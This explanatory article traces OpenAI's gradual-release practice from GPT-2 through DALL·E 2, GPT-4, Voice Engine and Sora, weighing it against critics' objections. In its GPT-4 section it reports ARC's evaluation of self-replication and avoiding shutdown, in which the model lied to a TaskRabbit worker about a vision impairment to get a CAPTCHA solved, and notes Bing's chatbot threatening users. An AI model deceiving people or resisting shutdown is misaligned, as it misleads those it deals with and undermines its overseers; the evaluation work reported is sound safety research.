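# OpenAI's iterative deployment: the case for gradual release and the record from DALL·E 2 to GPT-6 Astra

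## What iterative deployment means and OpenAI's case for it, 2019 to 2023

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing increasingly capable AI models and using lessons from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI has made it central to its approach to safety. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that this is safer than developing AI in private and then releasing one very powerful system. In a comment to a US government agency on models that anyone can download, OpenAI (2024) described the practice as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" while helping society adjust.

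Staged access differs from iterative deployment in that a company opens one model to successively larger groups of users, or opens the model's capabilities one at a time. The two practices often go together, but a company can do either without the other. A firm would be deploying iteratively without staging access if it released a modest chatbot to everyone at once, watched how people abused it, trained a stronger one with those abuses in mind, and released that to everyone at once too. A rival would be staging access without deploying iteratively if it worked in secret for five years, built one very powerful system, and admitted a hundred testers in January, ten thousand users in March and the public in June. The rival might fix many problems between January and June, but nobody outside the company would have used a weaker version of the system first.

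Common terms blur this difference. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses "gradual or staged release" for any release of a system in steps over time. According to *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "staged release" in 2019 meant publishing weaker versions of a model before the full one, but it now loosely means starting with few users and adding more later.

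### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published a version about 8% of that size. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

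OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model and moved to a "staged release" only in May, MIT Technology Review reported that August. It released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) justify the nine months as time to analyse the risks at each size, for researchers to prepare countermeasures, and for the public to learn to distrust what it reads.

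GPT-2 doesn't fit either definition cleanly. All four sizes already existed in February, so what OpenAI learned from the small model could affect only when it released the large one, not how it built it. Access was also partly staged, since research partners received the bigger versions months before the public did.

Fear of misuse was not the whole motive. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation, interviewed OpenAI staff about the decision. One recalled people warning the company not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018, and described generating fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport. The same person called the decision partly "symbolic": OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to withholding things before withholding became important. It also expected Google to publish similar work soon and wanted to frame the discussion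 first. (In 2025 the company recast its caution, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, as a product of the belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump.)

Many academics thought the fear was overblown. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) summarised their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press attention. "We're still very far away from the risks," Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and research director at Nvidia, told Axios for *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). Sam Bowman of New York University called the move a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed researchers down without any real long-term benefit to safety. Howard thought OpenAI had done the right thing but explained it badly. People who work on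 AI policy reacted largely positively, according to a retrospective by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

OpenAI's findings over the nine months mostly support the critics on the immediate danger. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and found people, mainly with little technical skill, discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was doing so. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that survey participants rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million version, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10, so the last step looked small. But monitoring forums mainly detects amateurs, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminal groups were doing. Their partners at the Middlebury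 Institute also showed that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda.

The delay did not stop others from replicating the model, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany with free computing time from Google, announced in June that he had replicated it and would publish the result. He dropped the plan after conversations with OpenAI and with a safety researcher, who persuaded him that the precedent mattered more than the model. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original. Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success because malicious actors had to wait about four to seven months longer to download a comparable model, though no one could withdraw such a model once it was public.

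### The GPT-3 private beta

OpenAI kept GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, on its own servers instead of publishing its weights. In June 2020 it offered access through an API, which lets outside software send text to the model and receive text in return. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the initial release as a free, two-month private beta for developers and researchers whom OpenAI approved. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by September, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

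OpenAI's launch announcement (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API. The first was that revenue would help pay for research. The second was that few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves. The third was that no one could foresee every use, so it felt "inherently safer" to widen access over time than to publish a model that OpenAI could not withdraw. The API served both the business and the safety case, which is one reason outsiders have found the two hard to separate.

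The safety reason is that every request passes through OpenAI's computers under a known account, so the company can scan the text going in and coming out, cap how much an account generates, and close the account. Developers who wanted to launch a product on GPT-3 had to pass a review, in which OpenAI asked who the users were, how open-ended the application was and how the developer would handle abuse. Shevlane points out that this changes the decision a company faces. OpenAI could permit one application of GPT-3 and refuse another, whereas with GPT-2 it could only choose whether to publish a given size of model, for good and bad uses alike.

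Two cases from Shevlane's research show how far such control reached. In April 2021 OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI had the game's makers add a filter, but it also flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", which annoyed other players. OpenAI did not notice Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley who had a doctoral student with API access run his prompts in the summer of 2020. Porr posted the resulting self-help articles as if a person had written them, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. He stopped by choice after two weeks. The articles were harmless as text, and OpenAI could not see where he posted them, which was what made them deceptive.

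### What OpenAI reported in 2022

OpenAI's retrospective *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) is the main early evidence that developers learn things from deployment that they would otherwise miss. OpenAI had built its rules and detection systems around the dangers its research had led it to expect, chiefly misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a model that writes code. It reported stopping "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promotions for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

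OpenAI limited the length of the text GPT-3 would produce because earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. It then piloted long-form generation with a small number of customers and found that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts that amplify misleading content or draw attention to it might be the greater risk.

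OpenAI also applied some of what it learned to later models, which separates iterative deployment from ordinary product monitoring. It found that academic test sets often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice, so it built its own classifiers for content such as hate speech, harassment and self-harm, and used them to filter training data. It admits that it filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively than it might have, because it thought of the model at the time as an internal research project.

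This is believable, though limited. The post includes unflattering admissions, such as that OpenAI was slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. It also shows that OpenAI's forecasts were wrong in specific ways and that people's use of its models exposed the errors.

The post does not show how much OpenAI learned from deployment, or how much harm was done along the way. OpenAI gives no violation rates for the pilot, and customers selected for a trial may well behave better than other users. The figure of "hundreds of actors" is hard to interpret without the number of users or an estimate of how many misusers went undetected, as Porr did. The post includes no incident statistics, though OpenAI hoped to share some later that year. OpenAI states that deployment enriched its understanding "far more than would have been possible through research alone", but no one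 tried research alone, and a few hundred paid testers free to try anything might have found the racist role-play quite quickly. No outsider checked OpenAI's claims. OpenAI nevertheless relied on this experience when it ended the API waitlist, citing greater confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

### The argument of "Planning for AGI and beyond"

In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI published Altman's post "Planning for AGI and beyond", which draws a general argument from this experience. The post uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The case for reaching AGI through successive releases contains three claims, and one could be false even if the others are true.

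One argument for iterative deployment is that use reveals what theory misses. Altman writes that what looks right in theory "often plays out more strangely than expected in practice", and that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far. He wants "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports this argument for misuse that a company can see in its logs. Applied to AGI, the argument also depends on lessons from weaker models carrying over to stronger ones. If some dangerous ability or behaviour appears only above a certain level of capability, years of experience below that level will not reveal it.

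Altman also claims that gradual release gives people, policymakers and institutions time to see what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low". The Decoder, a news site, quoted him putting it more bluntly, saying OpenAI would "try to make our mistakes while the stakes are low". This works only if the gaps between releases are long enough for institutions to act, the institutions do act, and the releases don't use up that time, for instance by spurring competitors to move faster. The post lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. Altman also expects that even if the transition to AI that improves itself starts slowly, it will go "pretty quickly in the final stages". This forecast is in tension with his claim, because society would have the most time to adapt early on, when it needs it least.

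The remaining claim is that many small steps avoid a situation where the world has only "one shot to get it right". This holds only if the steps really are small and people can survive and correct the mistakes. If a new model is far more capable than the last, admitting its users in batches does not make the jump between the models smaller. It may limit how many people an error reaches, if the error appears among the early users. An API helps with correction because the company can cut off access, but that does not undo what a user has already done.

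Altman qualifies the policy. He writes that OpenAI is becoming more cautious as its systems approach AGI, and that developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new ones. He also says OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted because releases were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, or speeding up an unsafe race. Critics soon objected that a gradual commercial rollout is not a form of risk management.

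The post sets no threshold for this condition and does not specify how anyone would measure the balance, who would decide that it had shifted, or what OpenAI would do instead. OpenAI partly answered these questions in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which ties release decisions to measured dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's 2024 comment, the company at that stage rated each model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and committed not to deploy a model unless safeguards brought its risk down to Medium or below. The framework covers malicious use reasonably well but leaves out the race between developers, which no test of a single model can measure.

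## The waitlists for DALL·E 2 and GPT-4, and the objection that gradual release is not a safety test

In April 2022, ten months before Altman published his general argument, OpenAI began giving people access to DALL·E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The company admitted a few trusted users, then up to a thousand people a week, then a million, then everyone. No other OpenAI release of 2022 or early 2023 was as gradual, so DALL·E 2 is a good case for judging whether staged access tested safety or only slowed the launch.

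### DALL·E 2, April to September 2022

OpenAI first gave access to DALL·E 2 to about 200 artists, researchers and other people it trusted. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported on 18 May that users had made over 3 million images. Of the images users downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts involved.

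That is at most 0.015%, or about one confirmed violation per 6,700 images downloaded or shared. The rate excludes images that users made but did not download or share, and Jang did not say how many of the 3 million those were. If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, there would have been at most 450 confirmed violations. The users were also people OpenAI had picked because it trusted them.

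OpenAI had asked these users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. Jang wrote that the company believed this request was limiting harm, and OpenAI kept the request in place as it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist.

On 20 July OpenAI announced a paid beta in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) and said it would invite a million people from the waitlist over the coming weeks. Each user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month after that, and could pay $15 for another 115, enough for about 460 images. Users could now sell the images they made. OpenAI also began using software to enforce its limits on faces, rejecting uploads that contained realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. The company said it had made its content filters more accurate, and it adjusted the system to produce a more varied set of people for prompts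 that didn't specify race or gender, such as "CEO".

This was a far bigger step than the one in May. At 1,000 people a week, OpenAI would have let in about 9,000 in the nine weeks between the two, though it had hoped to speed up, so the true number may be higher. A million invitations is more than a hundred times that, and OpenAI announced them without an updated violation rate.

The waitlist ended on 28 September. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The company credited sturdier filters against sexual and violent content and new techniques for detecting misuse, but again gave no rate. If the new users had behaved exactly like the trusted ones, May's ceiling would have allowed up to 300 confirmed violations a day. (OpenAI's September timeline dates the preview, the weekly admissions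 and the paid beta about a month earlier than its announcements at the time did.)

OpenAI described all this as "an iterative deployment approach". In practice, the company gave people access in stages and applied what it learned mostly to the filters and monitoring around that one model.

### Safety evidence and competitors

OpenAI soon had competitors. In June a developer released a small imitation of DALL·E 2, later called Craiyon, which set off a craze for generated images while only vetted people could use DALL·E 2 itself, as Field recounted in *OpenAI announced a million-person public beta for DALL-E 2*. Midjourney, a rival image generator, went into open beta in mid-July, just before OpenAI invited a million people to its own beta. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download. VentureBeat mentioned these more accessible rivals when it reported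 the end of OpenAI's waitlist a month later.

Safety work clearly changed the product. The limits on faces went from a request to a block, which makes sense when a company can no longer count on knowing its users. It's much harder to show that safety evidence determined how quickly OpenAI expanded access. If it had, OpenAI would probably have named in advance a violation rate low enough to justify admitting more people, and published the rate before each expansion. It published only one rate, with the smallest of the three expansions.

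The dates fit competition better, but they don't prove it, because a company that meant to charge for its product would have wanted a million customers with or without Midjourney. Caution probably explains the slow spring, and commercial pressure probably explains much of the jump in July. After August, a longer wait would have protected people less, since anyone turned away from DALL·E 2 could run Stable Diffusion on a computer OpenAI did not control.

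### ChatGPT without a queue, GPT-4 with one

ChatGPT's release was close to a pure case of iterative deployment without staged access. OpenAI opened the chatbot to the public in November 2022 with no waitlist, presenting it as a modest "research preview". OpenAI customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, which may be why the company published no detailed safety testing for it.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company used data from ChatGPT to train GPT-4 to make up fewer facts. On internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding information missing from a text it was given. OpenAI also applied what it learned from earlier models' use to make GPT-4 harder to trick into ignoring its rules. So OpenAI did use experience with weaker models to improve a stronger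 one, as Altman's argument requires. But GPT-4 was also more capable in general, and OpenAI did not isolate how much of the gain came from users' data.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and launched in March 2023. In between, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, probe the model. One of them connected it to a literature search, a chemical database and a purchasing tool, and got it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The same method could find substitutes for a dangerous compound. Nathan Labenz, an OpenAI customer whom the company invited to test the model, spent two months on it full-time. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he said he came away excited but convinced that alignment "does not happen by default".

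This was much more testing than ChatGPT had received, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was incomplete. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, gather money and avoid shutdown. ARC gave the model a program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. ARC found the model ineffective at the overall task. But ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the released version, which was better at solving problems and could take in more text. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the final version before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" about such abilities in the launched model, but it released GPT-4 without waiting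 for those tests.

Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, got GPT-4 immediately, while developers joined a waitlist for the API. This was a weaker form of staging than the DALL·E 2 preview, because willingness to pay for a subscription reveals nothing about how someone will behave.

Some members of the public had used GPT-4 before these subscribers did, through the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot that Microsoft launched in February. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that it ran partly on GPT-4. Bing also had a waitlist, but Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft planned to extend access to millions of users. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased model, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The chatbot later threatened some of its users.

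### The test in India

Microsoft may have exposed the public to GPT-4 even earlier. It had tested the Bing chatbot publicly in India in November 2022, and users there had already complained of similar behaviour, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Semafor noted that Microsoft did not at first disclose the test. People dispute whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4, and whether it had been approved by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviewed powerful models before release. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed.

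Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the accusation in a June 2024 New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. He said he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval, and that the board learned of it from reports of Bing acting strangely but did nothing to stop the wider rollout. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the Indian tests did not use an OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023.

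Later accounts contradict that denial. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. It also says that in the winter of 2022 he told them the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in the case in May 2026 that GPT-4 went into use in India before the board had reviewed it. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand and Hagey's relies on insiders, but together with Campbell's testimony they make an unapproved test of GPT-4 look likely.

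Whichever model it was, the episode raises a difficulty for the theory of gradual release. A small early test found a real fault, and three months later Microsoft launched a chatbot with much the same fault to a far larger audience. It limited conversations to five turns only after that launch went wrong. Early users can find faults, but that makes a release safer only if someone acts on them before more people get access.

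### Mizrahi's comparison with drug trials

At OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023, Altman called "gradual iterative deployment" the best way to address AI's safety challenges. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, replied that month in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill. He called the phrase "utterly empty as a safety measure", arguing that repeatedly releasing a product with known safety issues does nothing to fix them.

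Mizrahi imagined a drug company borrowing Altman's words to promote a drug with known safety issues. The company would urge people to start taking it now to get a feel for what the world would be like as such drugs improved. No one would accept this from a drug company, which must show that a drug is safe and effective before general sale, through trials on volunteers who have given informed consent. Mizrahi wanted AI companies to bear the same burden of proof.

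The DALL·E 2 preview had some features of such a trial. The first group was small, and its members had consented, at least in the sense that they chose to use an experimental system under a content policy. But unlike a drug, which mostly harms the person who takes it, a fake photograph harms the person it depicts, who has not consented.

The gradual releases also lacked other features of a safety test. OpenAI counted violations but did not announce beforehand what count would be acceptable. It compared early and final versions of GPT-4 in the laboratory, but it reported no comparison group of users, such as people with an older filter, so no one could tell how much the filters helped. It also published no stopping rule, meaning a level of abuse at which it would stop admitting users.

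Even if none of 1,000 early users commits a particular kind of serious abuse, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 4,500 people among 1.5 million users. That estimate also assumes that later users resemble the early ones, which is doubtful when a company chooses the early ones for being trustworthy.

OpenAI's best reply came before Mizrahi's article, in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), which argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because no one can predict all the ways people will abuse a system. Watching how people used its systems let OpenAI respond to real misuse, "not just theories about what misuse might look like". People misused GPT-3 in unexpected ways, which supports this argument.

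The comparison with drug trials has a weakness. Patients in a trial rarely try to use the drug to harm other people, but malicious users do this with AI, and few of them would volunteer for a study or misbehave while researchers watched. OpenAI can also tighten a filter or close an account within hours, while doctors can't take back a dose that a patient has swallowed. So Mizrahi goes too far when he writes that gradual release does "nothing".

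Mizrahi's point about the burden of proof still holds. Medicine also learns from general use, through the post-market studies he mentions, but those come after the company has shown that the drug is safe enough to sell. OpenAI's reply explains why monitoring after release is necessary, but not why it should replace a standard that the product must meet first, or why the company should judge whether the product has met one.

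Paul Barrett made a related complaint about testing products "in the wild", on paying customers and the public, in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024). He quoted Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defending the practice: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Barrett wanted companies to keep new products in the laboratory until they had fully tested them and made them safe. Taken literally, that would keep every general-purpose model off the market, because no one can test for every use. His more modest recommendation, to test more in the laboratory first, is harder to dismiss. ARC could have tested the final version of GPT-4 without exposing the public to it.

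### Releases and the race between developers

Each release may also push other companies to move faster, a harm that even a well-designed trial of one product would miss. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his early 2023 reply to Altman's February post, Scott Alexander argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" because they speed up the whole field and leave researchers less time to learn how to control dangerous systems. He noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he thought they had probably overreacted.

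Alexander also argued that OpenAI's reasoning did not support what it was doing. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release a model, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch Bing in February and was about to announce GPT-4. He wrote that nobody thought society had "even partially adapted" to any of them.

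He then tried to build a better case on OpenAI's behalf. A responsible company might race ahead now so that it could use its lead to slow down later, when models became dangerous and safety research was most useful. Fast progress now might also use up the easy improvements in software, so that later progress would depend on buying more computers, which is slow and easy for outsiders to notice. And an early, survivable scare might prompt governments to act in time.

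Alexander doubted all of this, mainly because leads don't last. He pointed out that small startups had produced Midjourney and Stable Diffusion within months of DALL·E. The waitlist didn't prevent that, because although it limited how many people could use DALL·E 2, a few hundred users posting pictures were enough to show every competitor what was possible. It's hard to know how much the pictures sped up those rivals, since OpenAI and others had been publishing the underlying research for years.

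In comments on a draft of Altman's post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, said that deploying weak systems would not help with the problems humanity gets only one chance to solve. He said the policy looked to him like a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making AI more capable, and that developers could learn a great deal by studying how their existing models work inside. His objection is broader than Alexander's because longer gaps between releases would not answer it if the dangerous change comes suddenly.

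Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in prediction contests. It asked them how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect "acceleration risk", its term for the risk of a race that lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's. OpenAI added that it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement has limited effect when anyone can easily try a new ability. It did not publish the size of the predicted effects, and it described its forecasting methods as experimental.

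ChatGPT's release had probably already pushed others to deploy, according to an article republished by the AI Now Institute. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, called the competition "a race to the bottom". OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4 partly because of the danger of racing. It did not take the further six months, and released the model in March 2023, the same month Google launched its chatbot, Bard.

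## The limited previews of Voice Engine and Sora, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI eventually admitted everyone on its waitlist for DALL·E 2. It also released Voice Engine, a model that imitates a particular person's voice, to a small group first, but expanded access far less. This was a limited preview, in which a company chooses the users itself and offers no public sign-up. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, also began as a limited preview, and OpenAI opened it to the public ten months later.

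### How Voice Engine works and who could use it

Voice Engine needs a 15-second recording of someone speaking and a text to read out. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make. To imitate someone new, it starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles that person reading the text. OpenAI doesn't have to retrain the model for each speaker, so copying a voice takes little time or computation.

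OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and released its capabilities one at a time. ChatGPT began using it to speak in September 2023. In November developers gained access through the API, which let them have text read aloud in one of six preset voices based on samples from professional actors. A few partners could also create custom voices from recordings of other people. OpenAI did not offer voice cloning to the public.

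OpenAI placed this work under its "iterative deployment framework", but most of it was staged access, since every level used the same model. The company did carry one precaution over to a later model, announcing in June 2024 that GPT-4o, which produces speech directly, would also speak only in preset voices.

### The launch that OpenAI scaled back

OpenAI had planned a bigger trial of Voice Engine. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company meant to add it to its API on 7 March 2024 as Custom Voices. The trial would have admitted 100 developers, favouring apps with a social benefit or "innovative and responsible" uses. OpenAI briefed reporters on a plan of this size, but when it announced Voice Engine on 29 March, developers had no way to apply. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The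 Straits Times, that OpenAI had scaled back the release after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers.

This is why some accounts mention 100 developers and others 10. The abandoned plan allowed up to 100, but Bloomberg and TechCrunch both reported at the time that about 10 had access. OpenAI named five of the partners. One was Dimagi, which used the model to coach community health workers in Swahili and Sheng. Another was Lifespan, a health system whose doctors recreated the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video she had made for school.

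OpenAI said the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year". That January, people in New Hampshire had received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice, made with other technology, urging them not to vote in the primary.

In this case, outside advice seems to have led OpenAI to narrow a release before it happened. The record of DALL·E 2 contains no clear example of that. OpenAI also gave up some business. TechCrunch saw documents listing Voice Engine at $15 per million characters, or less than $1 per hour of speech. ElevenLabs, a start-up that already sold voice cloning, charged about seven times as much for the same amount of text. Although the technology wasn't new, a cheap, high-quality tool from a famous company could have attracted many new users, including fraudsters.

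### What OpenAI asked of its partners and of everyone else

*Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, OpenAI's March 2024 announcement, set out the partners' obligations. They had to get explicit, informed consent from anyone whose voice they copied, and tell listeners that the speech was AI-generated. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices, or impersonate people or organisations without consent or a legal right. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI also ruled out the voices of minors, political figures and the dead. The company put an inaudible watermark in every clip so that it could trace the clip to the developer who made it, and it monitored how partners used the model.

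OpenAI thought any wide release would also need a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

It also called for changes that no AI company could make alone. It said that banks should stop verifying customers by voice and that governments should explore ways to protect people's voices. It added that the public needed to learn that AI can be used to deceive, and that developers needed better ways to trace where audio and video come from.

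This gave society time to adapt in a different way from the one in Altman's 2023 post. OpenAI told people what was coming without giving them the product, and it had been demonstrating the prototype to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023. Banks don't need access to a voice-cloning tool to learn that their security is weak. But OpenAI could have given them the same warning without any preview partners, because a Vice reporter had already fooled a bank's voice check with a clone, as TechCrunch noted.

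### Voice cloning in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 BGR found that OpenAI still offered Voice Engine only to a short list of partners. The company said it was learning from their uses, which by then included speech therapy, customer support and video game characters. That December, in *Updates for developers building with voice*, OpenAI's Derek Salama (2025) announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, the name from the abandoned launch. Salama wrote that, to ensure safe use, OpenAI still limited the feature to "eligible customers", who had to go through its sales staff.

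In October 2026, OpenAI still limited voice cloning to approved organisations, according to its guide for developers. An approved organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings. For each voice, it must upload a sample of up to 60 seconds and a separate recording of the same speaker reading a set consent statement. Any API customer can now create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent, but OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for an imitation of a real person. The company had widened access without ever opening cloning to the public. It later took a similar approach to its models' cybersecurity abilities, limiting them to vetted users.

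The consent check lets software enforce the 2024 condition against cloning people without their knowledge, but unless OpenAI makes exceptions, it can also exclude some of the people with the best reason to want a clone. Lifespan's patient, for example, had lost her fluent speech and might not have been able to read the sentence aloud. A fraudster could in principle use another company's tool to read the sentence in a victim's voice, though someone with that tool would have little need for OpenAI's.

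Other companies sold voice-cloning tools throughout this period. TechCrunch reported that ElevenLabs, Respeecher and other start-ups had offered them for years before OpenAI's announcement, as had Amazon, Google and Microsoft. 4chan users had used ElevenLabs to make hateful recordings imitating celebrities such as Emma Watson. By 2026 xAI let customers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes, and Google's *Voice replication* described a similar service for developers. People could also run a cloning model themselves. *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS* (Ronacher, 2026) explained how to do this with a free model that needs only a few seconds of audio.

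OpenAI's restraint thus controlled the use of its own model, but it could not keep voice cloning from the public. It's hard to say how much fraud this restraint prevented. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on how common or serious it is remains limited.

### Sora, from preview to closure

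OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024 and let only selected testers use it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Testing AI-Generated Voice Mimicry in Limited Private Preview* compared this with the company's later handling of Voice Engine. Sora, however, later became a public product.

Before the public launch, some of the artists testing Sora accused OpenAI of "art washing" in an open letter. They complained that hundreds of artists were providing "unpaid labor through bug testing, feedback and experimental work" for a company valued at $150 billion. updown.ru's *OpenAI’s ‘Art Washing’ Sora App is Dead; Deal With Disney Scrapped* (2026), which quotes the letter, says they also leaked the app's source code. That is doubtful, because testers of a model that runs on a company's servers normally don't have its code. They more likely shared their access. Either way, some of the testers OpenAI had picked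 broke its rules for a reason unrelated to deepfakes.

OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024, but only to adults and not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. It restricted uploads of images of people and gave priority to blocking sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, partly by filtering and monitoring uploads.

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described more realistic video with matching dialogue and sound effects. The *Sora 2 System Card* said the model would be available on the web, in a new iPhone app and later through the API. The app was a social network where people shared short generated videos. OpenAI admitted users by invitation at first and let people decide whether others could use their likeness.

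The app went viral and alarmed Hollywood (AP, 2026). The consent rules did not cover historical figures, and users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate considered disrespectful. That October, OpenAI and the estate said in a joint statement that OpenAI had paused depictions of King while it strengthened its safeguards. They added that representatives of other public figures could ask OpenAI to stop using their likenesses. Altman also promised copyright holders more control over their characters.

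A few testers could have quickly discovered that Sora 2 would make videos of King, but not how many people would want to make them or how a family would feel seeing them spread through a popular feed. The harm came from the number of videos and the size of their audience as well as from what the model could do. The first Sora offered little guidance on this because it had no app for sharing videos this way. Lessons from an earlier model may therefore not carry over when OpenAI changes how people share what a new model makes.

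OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March 2026. It closed the app and website on 26 April and scheduled the API to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. It did not cite safety as a reason. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power, which OpenAI wanted for business products as competition from Anthropic and Google grew. The app was also losing popularity, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. The Sora team had proposed a new model that would make videos inside ChatGPT, but *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says the company balked at the cost of training it. By October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI might bring it back.

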